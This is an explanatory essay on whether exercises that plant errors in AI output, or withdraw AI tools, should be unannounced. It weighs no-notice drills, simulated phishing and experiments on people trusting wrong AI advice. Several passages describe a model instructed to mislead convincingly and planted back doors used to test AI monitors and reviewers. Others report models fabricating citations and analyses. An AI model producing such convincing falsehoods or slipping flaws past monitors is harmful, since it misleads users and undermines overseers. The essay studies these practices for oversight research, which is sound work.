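# Should AI failure exercises be unannounced? Evidence from no-notice drills and simulated phishing

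## What an unannounced exercise is, and what it would mean for AI failures

An unannounced, or no-notice, exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency or fault that participants learn about only when it starts or after it ends. Hospitals, armed forces and computer security departments run these exercises because people who expect a test tend to prepare for it. Organisations that depend on artificial intelligence (AI) can also rehearse its failure, by withdrawing an AI tool or giving staff faulty output, and must decide whom to warn. Hardly anyone has published results from unannounced AI failure exercises, so most of the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

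In a hypothetical example, an insurance company's claims office uses an AI assistant to condense each claim file into half a page, which handlers read before they approve or refuse a payment. One Tuesday, without telling the handlers, management has exercise staff alter one summary in twenty. One altered summary dates a burst pipe two days before the policy began. Another leaves out the letter in which a surgeon revised an earlier opinion. The summaries still read as smoothly as before. A supervisor who knows about the exercise holds back every affected decision before a letter reaches a claimant.

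Suppose management had told everyone about the exercise the Friday before. On Tuesday the handlers would open the original files, compare them with the summaries and probably catch most of the errors. This would show management that staff can find such errors when they look for them, whereas an unannounced exercise would show whether they look at all on an ordinary day with a full queue. But without a warning, the handlers would discover afterwards that their employer had fed them false information. The next time a summary seemed odd, some might wonder whether it was a real fault or another test, and whether to bother reporting it.

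An inject is any event that exercise staff introduce. An altered summary is a type of inject called a planted error, which is a deliberate mistake placed in AI output to see whether a person catches it. The supervisor is a trusted agent, an insider who knows about a no-notice exercise, helps to run it and can stop it. A reliance drill is an exercise that worsens an AI system's output to test whether its user follows bad advice. It yields two main numbers. The failure rate is the share of people tested who accept the planted error, and the report rate is the share who tell the responsible team about it. A handler who corrects the wrong date but doesn't report it has not failed, but colleagues go on receiving bad summaries.

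### Degrees of notice

In an announced exercise, participants know the date and nature of the test beforehand. Under general notice, they know that tests will happen, but not when or in what form. In a no-notice exercise, they don't know that any test will happen.

Many employers tell staff that they run simulated phishing tests, but not when. The security team or a contractor sends staff a fake scam email with a lure, a story meant to get them to click, such as a missed parcel, an unpaid invoice or a change to the holiday allowance. Each copy has its own link, so the software can record who clicked, who entered a password and who forwarded the message to the security team. Someone who clicks may be taken straight to a page of teaching material, which is called embedded training.

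An exercise can be called unannounced even though some people know about it in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Notice Interoperability Exercise Program* (2008), an instruction for exercises across the US armed forces, gives the participating commands little or no notice, but a small group of planners starts meeting about 15 months ahead. Trusted agents in the commands hear early enough to adjust their budgets if the exercise falls late in the financial year, and senior members of the participating organisations normally get a message two to three days before the start. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's account of its annual disaster tests, describes a similar arrangement. The company took down several data-centre clusters, infrastructure hubs and offices without notice, while experts in a command centre followed every test and were ready to reverse it.

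In the claims office, the director and the engineers who alter the summaries have to know everything. Team managers could be told too, but their behaviour might then give the exercise away. Keeping it from them would test them as well. Security staff who aren't warned may take the strange output for an attack and shut down the assistant across the company, which could be the reaction management wants to see or an expensive false alarm. Claimants know nothing about the exercise, and unlike the handlers, they never took a job that might include being tested. Whether any of these people should be asked for consent is a separate question.

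Organisers can also announce an exercise but withhold some of its content. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*, 600 participants across six hospitals and other units had more than four months to prepare for a simulated loss of their computer systems. At one hospital, Howard County General, the organisers still added scenarios the command team did not expect.

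### Measuring, training and testing procedures

How much surprise an exercise needs depends on its purpose, and measurement needs the most. If management wants to know how often handlers accept a wrong summary, any warning that makes them read more carefully for the day will distort the result. General notice that planted errors turn up now and then is less of a problem. Handlers will perhaps read more carefully all year, but the test will still correctly measure how the office works while the programme lasts. Surprise also ends quickly, because once somebody calls across the room that the summaries are wrong, everyone who hears has been warned.

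In principle, training doesn't need surprise. A handler can practise checking summaries against files, knowing that some of the summaries are wrong, and repeat the task until it becomes quick. The argument for surprise is that the hard part is remembering to check when nothing prompts it. Advocates of embedded training also hope that people will pay attention to a lesson when they have just made a mistake. Researchers have tested that hope in randomised trials of simulated phishing.

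Testing procedures means finding out whether the organisation can respond. It needs to know whom a handler should tell, who has the authority to switch the assistant off, how to trace the claims that went through on bad summaries, and how to carry on by hand. Even an announced exercise reveals many of the gaps, such as a missing telephone number. In Google's first disaster test, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. But advance warning hides how prepared an organisation is on an ordinary day. Participants at Johns Hopkins used their months of notice to print telephone lists and back up copies of patient records. This presumably left the hospitals better equipped for a real outage, which is a large part of the purpose of a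 drill, but it also means that the results cannot show how they would have coped before they heard about it.

Hospitals often combine training with a test of procedures through in situ simulation, a medical exercise held in the real ward with the staff on duty. A team answers a call and treats a mannequin or an actor in place of a patient. The staff use their own equipment, drug cupboards and telephones while observers record delays and missing items. In a debrief afterwards, participants learn what the organisers staged and what the observers found. Hospitals run these simulations both with and without notice.

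### Visible and silent failures

If the assistant in the claims office stops answering, everyone sees it within minutes and the exercise begins with their response. If it produces fluent but wrong summaries, someone has to notice the errors first. A handler who hears on Friday that Tuesday's summaries will contain errors no longer has to notice anything, so the warning removes what the exercise was supposed to test. Warning people about an outage affects the test much less. It lets them prepare, as at Johns Hopkins, but they would have seen the outage anyway.

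*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies AI failures by how they are discovered. A failure is immediate if an alert fires within minutes, delayed if people discover it within hours or days, and silent if it surfaces only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify from court documents, regulatory filings and similar records, 53% were silent. This percentage is rough because public records over-represent failures that ended in a dispute and omit any that nobody has discovered yet. In one well-known silent failure, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court cases ChatGPT had made up. The citations looked real, and the lawyer's own review did not catch them.

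Everyday use shows something similar. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It marked 62,557 of them as containing a failure. Of those, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. Many of the conversations were a single question and answer, which gave the user little chance to object; among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single questions again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this is weak evidence because no user saw the new answers.

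"Invisible" here means invisible to whoever monitors the conversation. A user who recognises a wrong answer and closes the window leaves the same trace as one who believes it. Managers of a claims office find the same ambiguity in their logs. Planted errors are one way to resolve it, because the exercise staff know which summaries are wrong and can see what each handler did with them.

The person reading the output may also be the main safeguard. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system, in which language models carry out scheduled jobs and send the results to their owner. Each failure had a silent phase, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, when the automated indicators showed nothing wrong. In one case, a logging bug passed the text of an error page to a language model, which turned it into a confident industry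 analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". Wu calls this "fail-plausible". A human reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests caught close to none. Because this is one person's system and Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, the figures cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere, but they suggest that it would be informative to test whether readers notice them.

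Some of that testing can be done without deceiving staff. Wu deliberately broke parts of the system to see whether each alarm would go off. This precaution looks sensible, since 67 of the automated checks had been running on empty commands for months. Engineers in the claims office could likewise plant errors in summaries and check, before any handler reads them, whether their monitoring software flags the errors. If the software catches nearly everything, there may be little reason to test the handlers by surprise.

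### AI exercises so far

US guidance on emergency exercises, as summarised by NOAA, the ocean and weather agency, divides them into discussion-based and operations-based types. Most of the AI exercises that organisations have publicised are discussion-based, in particular tabletop exercises. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes the simplest form, in which a facilitator presents a scenario to a room of people who would have to deal with it and talks them through the questions it raises.

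In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an early tabletop exercise on AI security incidents at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours working through a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. A second exercise, with companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, tested a draft handbook for handling such incidents. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern response plans and information sharing. The participants knew the incident was fictional, so the exercise could test procedures but not whether anyone would have noticed the problem at work.

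More recent exercises follow the same pattern. The Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted* (2026), an online session scheduled for 24 June, invited participants to identify where their organisations depend on AI and which of their controls could be exposed if it fails or is misused. BCI (2026), a professional body for business continuity managers, advertised a session for 1 October in which an approved AI tool exposes sensitive information and disrupts critical services. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three tabletops with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenarios, criminals used a capable AI model for cyberattacks, which is quite different from an office assistant getting its facts wrong.

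### How close the available evidence comes

Experiments with wrong AI advice most closely resemble the claims office example in content. Participants receive plausible false output, and researchers count how many accept it. The results bear directly on over-reliance, which means following AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone. But participants usually know they are in a study, and few have a queue of real claims to process or a job at stake.

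Simulated phishing has the setting closest to that of an AI failure exercise. Employees sit at their own desks, do not know the date, and meet one false item among many genuine ones. There are often enough employees for randomised trials. An important difference is that security teams have spent years telling staff to distrust emails that appear to come from outside or imitate a colleague, whereas the AI summary comes from a tool that the employer bought and told them to use. Checking is also quicker for phishing, since glancing at a sender's address takes seconds, while reading a claim file properly may use up all the time that the assistant saves.

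No-notice drills in hospitals and in military and emergency command involve trained teams in their own workplaces, but many rehearse emergencies that nobody could overlook, such as a cardiac arrest. They are therefore a better guide to exercises that withdraw an AI tool than to exercises that corrupt its output, which staff might not notice.

Evidence on the costs of surprise comes from surveys and interviews on stress and trust, public disputes over deceptive tests, and some research on whether tests change how people report real incidents. Much of it also concerns phishing, where the employer imitates a scammer. In the claims office, the employer would be faking a failure in its own tool, and staff might resent that less than a fake scam, or much more. No published study appears to have measured this.

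## The proposal to plant mistakes in AI advice without warning

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the reliance drill, the kind of exercise the claims office runs. The paper argues that such drills should become a standard way of managing risk. It describes a procedure but reports no results. One of its motivating cases is a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Police later concluded that the human driver could have avoided the crash by relying less on the system and watching the road.

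### What counts as over-reliance

Hunter and colleagues treat following AI advice as over-reliance only if the person would have solved the problem better alone. Most researchers use a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect AI advice as over-reliance.

The same behaviour can count as over-reliance under one definition and not the other. Suppose a junior doctor accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis in a case they would also have misdiagnosed alone. This is over-reliance under the simpler definition but not under Hunter and colleagues', which requires that the doctor would have done better alone. A drill shows only that the doctor accepted the diagnosis. To judge over-reliance in the stricter sense, the investigators must also measure or assume how well the doctor does unaided.

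### The procedure

The procedure has five steps: decide how to impair the AI, assess the risks, run the drill, check for unintended harm, and correct any over-reliance.

The planted mistake can't be too obvious, but it must be bad enough that the user would have done better without the AI. How severe it needs to be depends on the work. A minor mistake is enough if a person with enough time would make no errors and a small slip ruins the result. If speed matters as much as accuracy, a quick and roughly correct answer may be better than a slow and perfect one, so a user who lets a small error through may be behaving sensibly. Investigators then have to decide how severe the mistake should be. When they can't, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity and asking whether the organisation can tolerate the ones that people miss.

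Investigators can edit an AI system's output by hand or give the system a hidden instruction to mislead. The paper demonstrates the second method on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with an exam question about a breathless patient whose second heart sound is widely split. The model typically gives the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When instructed to give a false answer as convincingly as possible, it chose a narrowed heart valve and added a short, false explanation. Instructing the model takes less work than editing by hand, but someone still has to check that each altered answer contains the intended kind of mistake. An error designed to convince may be harder to spot than the system's own errors, in which case the drill would overstate how often people miss real ones.

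The paper needs to define a pass more carefully. In one example, medical students pass only if they identify and report every mistake. Elsewhere, users pass if they recognise and reject the bad advice. A student who corrects the diagnosis without reporting the mistake would fail under the first rule but pass under the second.

People who fail get a warning at first, and those who keep failing might take a course on habits such as using checklists. If many people fail, the paper treats this as a possible fault in the organisation, which could add fail-safes, have the AI explain its reasoning or, in the extreme case, stop using it.

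### The comparison with simulated phishing

Hunter and colleagues describe reliance drills as a generalisation of simulated phishing, and suggest "simulated AI hallucinations" as another name for them. They use the comparison mainly to argue that drills could become a viable business. Large companies could run their own, as many do with phishing tests, and smaller ones could hire specialists to run the drill and write a safety report. Demand might come from clients who want reassurance, from insurers, who tend to charge less when a customer manages risk well, or from regulation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to rely on the output automatically, but this is far from requiring drills.

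The paper concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a fake phishing email is an extra message, which an employee can delete without affecting their work. An altered draft or summary replaces help that the employee needed for a real patient or claimant. The drill therefore delays work even when the employee catches the mistake, and can harm the patient or claimant when the employee misses it.

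### Realism against risk

Drills are most realistic when they interrupt normal work unpredictably, but a separate test environment is safer, though people may behave differently there. Hunter and colleagues base the choice on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it does serious harm. They advise less confidence where staff work under time pressure, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or there are few fail-safes. The claims office does fairly well on these criteria because a supervisor can hold back a letter. A hospital ward is harder, since a doctor may move within minutes from routine work to an emergency in which false information from a diagnostic tool would be dangerous. For such places, Hunter and colleagues suggest having a manager secretly choose the time of the drill, or giving some doctors the power to suspend all drills.

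Doctors can use a right to suspend drills only if they know that drills take place. The paper calls its realistic version "unannounced", but only the exact timing is a surprise. Doctors could still be told in advance that there will be drills, and after the first debrief they would almost certainly know anyway.

The paper gives nuclear command and control as an example of a setting where the risk is always too high. It would be extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user there, so the drill has to take place in a dedicated training environment, which makes it less realistic. The paper applies the same rule to military operators who use AI to pick out threats from satellite data and intelligence reports. It proposes a long exercise to recover some realism, since operators would have to stay vigilant as they would on a real shift. That seems reasonable if the main danger is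 fading attention, though operators in a training room still know that nobody will die if they miss something.

### Doctors' email drafts

The paper's main example is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails. The example is hypothetical, but hospitals have piloted such tools. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, including some on live use in patient record systems.

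In the proposed drill, the assistant inserts a small amount of medically inaccurate information into perhaps one draft in a thousand. A doctor who tries to send the draft is flagged as potentially over-reliant and immediately told about the mistake. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors are generally accurate when writing unaided, so any error that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than the doctor's own work. They rate the risk as fairly low because the system could prevent doctors from sending any emails during the drill, and most messages to patients aren't urgent. A doctor with an urgent message could suspend the drill. In a poster on the same proposal, Hunter and colleagues add that the doctors' managers could choose the exact timing to avoid critical tasks.

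The block on sending could give the drill away, because a doctor whose ordinary messages stop going out will wonder why. Holding back only the altered message, after the doctor presses "send", would be less noticeable. But blocking an email protects only the patient it was meant for. A doctor who believes the wrong dose could repeat it to the next patient they meet in the corridor, so the correction has to come quickly.

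Hunter and colleagues also foresee harm to staff and to how they use AI. They ask investigators to monitor morale and mental health because employees may become anxious if their employer might trick them at any moment. People may overcorrect and reject good advice, such as an accurate diagnosis that they would have missed. Some may switch to AI tools from the internet that the employer doesn't monitor. If the doctors who rely most on AI make this switch, the failure rate among those still using the official assistant will fall, and the hospital may mistakenly think the drills are working. Hunter and colleagues propose a debrief after each drill to explain its purpose, warn that outside tools may be unreliable or insecure, and remind doctors that AI can also catch illnesses they might overlook. They offer no evidence on how common these reactions would be or whether a debrief prevents them.

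AI drafts already contain mistakes. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that a doctor could end up as an "AI janitor". If genuine errors are much more common than one draft in a thousand, planted ones add little to the doctor's burden. A hospital could then also learn a good deal without deceiving anyone, by having a second clinician compare a sample of drafts with the replies doctors sent.

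### How many planted errors a result needs

Altering one draft in a thousand would expose doctors to very few planted errors. A doctor who receives 30 drafts a day would see about one every seven working weeks.

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the share of planted errors that this doctor catches, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of trials is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the true detection rate and d is the margin of error. The hospital doesn't know p, so it assumes the worst case, 0.5. With d = 0.1, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 trials. At 0.03 trials a day, these would take 3,200 working days, or nearly 14 years at 230 working days a year. If the hospital knew that the doctor caught about 90% of errors, it would need only around 35 trials, but these would still take five years.

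The same low rate of planted errors is enough for a group. Three hundred doctors with 30 drafts each per day would together see nine planted errors a day and reach 96 in about 11 days.

| Who is tested | Drafts per doctor per day | Share altered | Planted errors per day | Working days to reach 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 3,200 |
| One doctor | 150 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 640 |
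| One doctor | 30 | 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 320 |
| 300 doctors | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 11 |

The row with 150 drafts is a generous upper limit. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care doctors typically process about 150 inbox messages of all kinds a day, and many of those would need no drafted reply. Many drafts also go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. If only one planted error in five reaches someone who means to use the draft, the 300 doctors need about 55 days instead of 11. It may also be impossible to tell from the logs which trials count, because a doctor who spots the mistake and discards the draft looks the same as one who never reads drafts.

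The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated tests of the same person are correlated, since a careless reader tends to be careless each time. As a result, 96 trials on ten doctors give less information about doctors in general than 96 trials on 96 doctors. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 9.6 trials per doctor and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 2.7 and the margin of error grows from 10 points to between 16 and 17. The correction hardly matters in the 11-day drill with 300 doctors, because few of them would meet more than one planted error.

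A hospital could therefore learn within weeks roughly how often its doctors as a group miss this type of mistake. Finding out whether a training course helped would take longer, because the difference between two separate estimates, each with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, has a margin of about 14 points.

Individual results are much weaker evidence. Over a year a doctor would meet about seven planted errors. A doctor who catches 90% of such errors still has a 52% chance of missing at least one, and a 15% chance of missing two or more. One who catches only 70% has an 8% chance of catching all seven. A miss is a fair reason to show a doctor what they overlooked, which is how Hunter and colleagues would begin, but it is a poor basis for ranking or disciplining doctors. Repeated misses over a year aren't much better. Planting errors more often would yield more data on each doctor,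 but doctors would also come to expect them, so the results would be less representative of an ordinary day.

### The proposed trial, and what has happened since

Hunter and colleagues also outlined a randomised trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would receive AI advice on every question, and a third would receive the same advice but also undergo a drill. In the drill, they would get deliberately wrong advice on one or two unscored questions, then feedback on how they handled it.

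The researchers would look for questions that the unaided students answered correctly more often than the students with AI. If the drill group had fewer of these questions than the ordinary AI group, the drill would have reduced over-reliance. The unaided students provide the baseline that the paper's definition calls for, at least at the group level. The researchers would also compare total scores, because a drill that made students reject good advice could leave them worse off overall. An optional fourth group would see the wrong advice without the feedback, which would help separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the wrong advice.

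This design would test whether a drill changes behaviour over the rest of an hour, but not whether surprise is necessary, because no group is told in advance that some of the advice will be wrong. Adding such a group would take little extra work and would address the claims office's choice more directly than anything in the original plan. The participants would still be students taking a test, without waiting patients or an employer they might resent.

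As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published results from this trial or from a reliance drill in a working organisation. Researchers have run related laboratory experiments, such as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Peters (2026), of the consulting firm RGP, also draws on simulated phishing and recommends "injected failures" to keep reviewers able to recognise a wrong answer, but gives no data. One planted error every seven weeks may be too few to maintain this skill.

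In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) make the most specific recent proposal. They want the companies that build the most advanced AI to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, in the work of their internal AI agents. The companies would then report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research, which published the report, has already planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. Sample size would be a problem here too. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, so even if one in ten contained a planted flaw, 96 trials would take about 19 weeks.

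Other industries have used similar tests on real work for some time. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are known only to the regulator. These precedents suggest that regular tests with planted items are workable for people whose whole job is checking. They may not apply to a doctor answering email or a claims handler with a full queue, who has other work to do. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

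## Experiments in which people are given wrong AI advice

Before the claims office plants any errors, its managers would want to know how many more errors handlers catch when warned, and whether handlers who have encountered planted errors catch more afterwards. Psychologists have tested both by giving people deliberately wrong advice, mostly volunteers with nothing at stake.

### Warnings about AI error

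*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on warnings. In three experiments, participants played clinicians who diagnose a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. For half of them, more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was ill, and for the other half it meant the opposite. They practised the rule and then classified 60 samples, each with a simulated AI's recommendation above it. The recommendation was wrong for the ten samples with one particular mix of colours, which was close to an even split but still easy to judge by eye.

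The first experiment divided 175 university students into three groups. On the ten samples with wrong advice, students who had read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time. The error rate was 20% among those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who had read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third used the same warning with 243 new participants, and it made almost no difference while the AI was switched on.

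| Experiment | Warning | Errors on wrongly advised samples, warned | Same, unwarned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | 16 points |
| 2 | General | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
| 3 | General | 32% | 35% | 3 points |

The third experiment also had a group that worked without AI, which got only 4% of the same samples wrong. Hunter and colleagues' strict definition of over-reliance requires this baseline. Without AI, people in the other two groups would have avoided nearly all their errors.

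The statistical support is weaker than the first two rows suggest. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only on the last five of the ten samples with wrong advice. It did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy. The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, so the wording can't explain its much smaller difference.

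Averaging the three differences, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a reduction of about 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17. The three results vary no more than chance would produce if the true effect were the same in each experiment. A warning therefore probably helps somewhat, but the estimate could be well off because it comes from only three short experiments with the same task.

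A warning could also make people reject good advice. Here it did not, since warned and unwarned participants performed about equally well on the samples where the AI was right. But the task was so easy that they hardly needed the AI. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model, and a study in which participants followed an AI's wrong advice despite knowing about its limitations.

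### How far a warning distorts a test

Across the three experiments, unwarned participants followed the wrong advice about 31% of the time. Subtracting the 11-point effect of a warning leaves about 20% for people who have been warned. If the same rates held in the claims office, handlers would miss 20% of errors in an announced exercise and 31% on an ordinary day, so the exercise would understate the everyday failure rate by about a third. If management tolerated one missed error in four, the office would pass an announced test and fail an unannounced one.

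The real gap could easily be larger. Participants read only that AI can be wrong, or how often it is wrong, whereas the handlers would learn on Friday that somebody had put errors into Tuesday's summaries. Checking a tissue sample also takes only a glance, while checking a claim summary means opening the file and reading it. Handlers may well skip that unless they have a reason to do it, so a warning could change their behaviour more. But handlers who have used the assistant for a year may already know that it makes mistakes, so a warning may add less. The unwarned figure is also an imperfect measure of everyday vigilance, because participants may have been more attentive than usual knowing they were in a study, or less attentive knowing the patients were imaginary.

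The office could measure its own gap by warning a random half of the handlers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 31% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors needed in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.31 and p₂ = 0.20, this gives 7.84 × 0.374 / 0.0121, or about 240 per group. If one summary in twenty were altered, the office would have to process nearly 10,000 summaries, and more if the same handlers each met several planted errors. It would also have to keep the warned half from mentioning the exercise to the others, which is probably harder.

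### Meeting errors beforehand

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early AI errors make people more careful. The researchers asked 2,784 paid online participants in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. On each of ten screens, participants saw a table and a figure and were asked whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were all correct for a random half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

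The early errors made no meaningful difference. Both groups missed about the same share of the later errors and wrongly rejected about the same share of correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have held firm beliefs about AI, or that they checked each figure afresh. The sample is large enough that a strong effect would probably have shown up.

This result may not carry over to a drill for two other reasons. Participants had to say on every screen whether the AI was right, which put them in much the same position as handlers who have been warned. The described procedure also includes no feedback on the first three figures, so a participant who accepted all three wrong ones would have had no reason to grow suspicious.

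Vicente and Matute's first experiment supports the same conclusion. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its advice more often on the last five samples where it was wrong than on the first five. Yet afterwards they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. They seem to have realised that the AI made mistakes without getting better at rejecting its wrong advice.

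Older research is more encouraging. Between 2006 and 2010, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how experiencing an automated aid's failures affects trainees. In a 2008 study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The aid was supposed to raise an alarm when something broke, diagnose the fault and recommend a repair. All the students learned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

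The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it failed to raise an alarm, 80% of those who had received only the warning overlooked the fault until the system had reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared, at 22% against 18%. Experiencing one missed alarm during the test seems to have had most of the effect of the training. These percentages are based on only about ten people per group, but the first difference is still statistically significant.

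At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. If this holds for AI summaries, handlers who have been misled by wrong dates may start checking dates but still overlook a missing letter from a surgeon.

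*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. The researchers again warned all participants to cross-check the aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The early failure still affected checking after two hours. Students who had experienced it looked up 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% in the other group. The difference is small, partly because almost everyone checked carefully.

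Feedback may explain why early errors helped in Berlin and made no difference to Beck and colleagues' participants. In the 2010 simulation, a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis soon found out, because the alarm stayed red after the repair and the student had to control the system by hand. The Berlin students also had hours of training and a much more demanding task, so feedback is not the only possible explanation. The trial that Hunter and colleagues proposed would test it if the trial included the optional group that sees wrong advice without feedback. Until someone runs that trial, an office that wants handlers to learn from planted errors has good reason to tell them promptly what they missed.

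Some people keep making errors even with feedback. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to make errors by relying on an imperfect decision aid. The Berlin results are compatible with this, since failure training reduced some errors but did not eliminate them, and it had no effect on others.

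Reichenbach and colleagues also examined how the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis made their mistake. Six had not looked up all the necessary readings. The other five had opened every reading and still accepted the diagnosis, four of them apparently without taking in what they saw. A log showing that a handler opened the original claim file is therefore weak evidence that the handler checked the summary against it.

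### Which errors people miss

A failure rate also depends on which errors the organisers plant. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% when the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the reporting rules to spot the error, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of each screen. These differences are much larger than the estimated effect of a warning.

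If a drill in the claims office used only impossible dates, handlers could do well on it while still accepting misreadings of the policy terms, and management would not know. Beck and colleagues based the errors they used on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of tables. An office could similarly use real errors from past complaints and audits, but this would leave out any type of error that nobody has yet discovered.

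The effort needed to report an error can also affect how many errors people report. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the rest only had to click. Those who had to enter corrections marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. If a handler has to fill in a long form to challenge a summary, a drill may partly measure how much people dislike the form. Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

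*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people treat an AI's error differently from a colleague's. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had assigned the grade, others that an AI had. For some teachers the grade was too low, because the student had answered four of five parts correctly and deserved an 8. For others it was too high, because the student had answered only one part correctly and deserved a 2. The teachers also saw a list of which parts were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade before entering their own.

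The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

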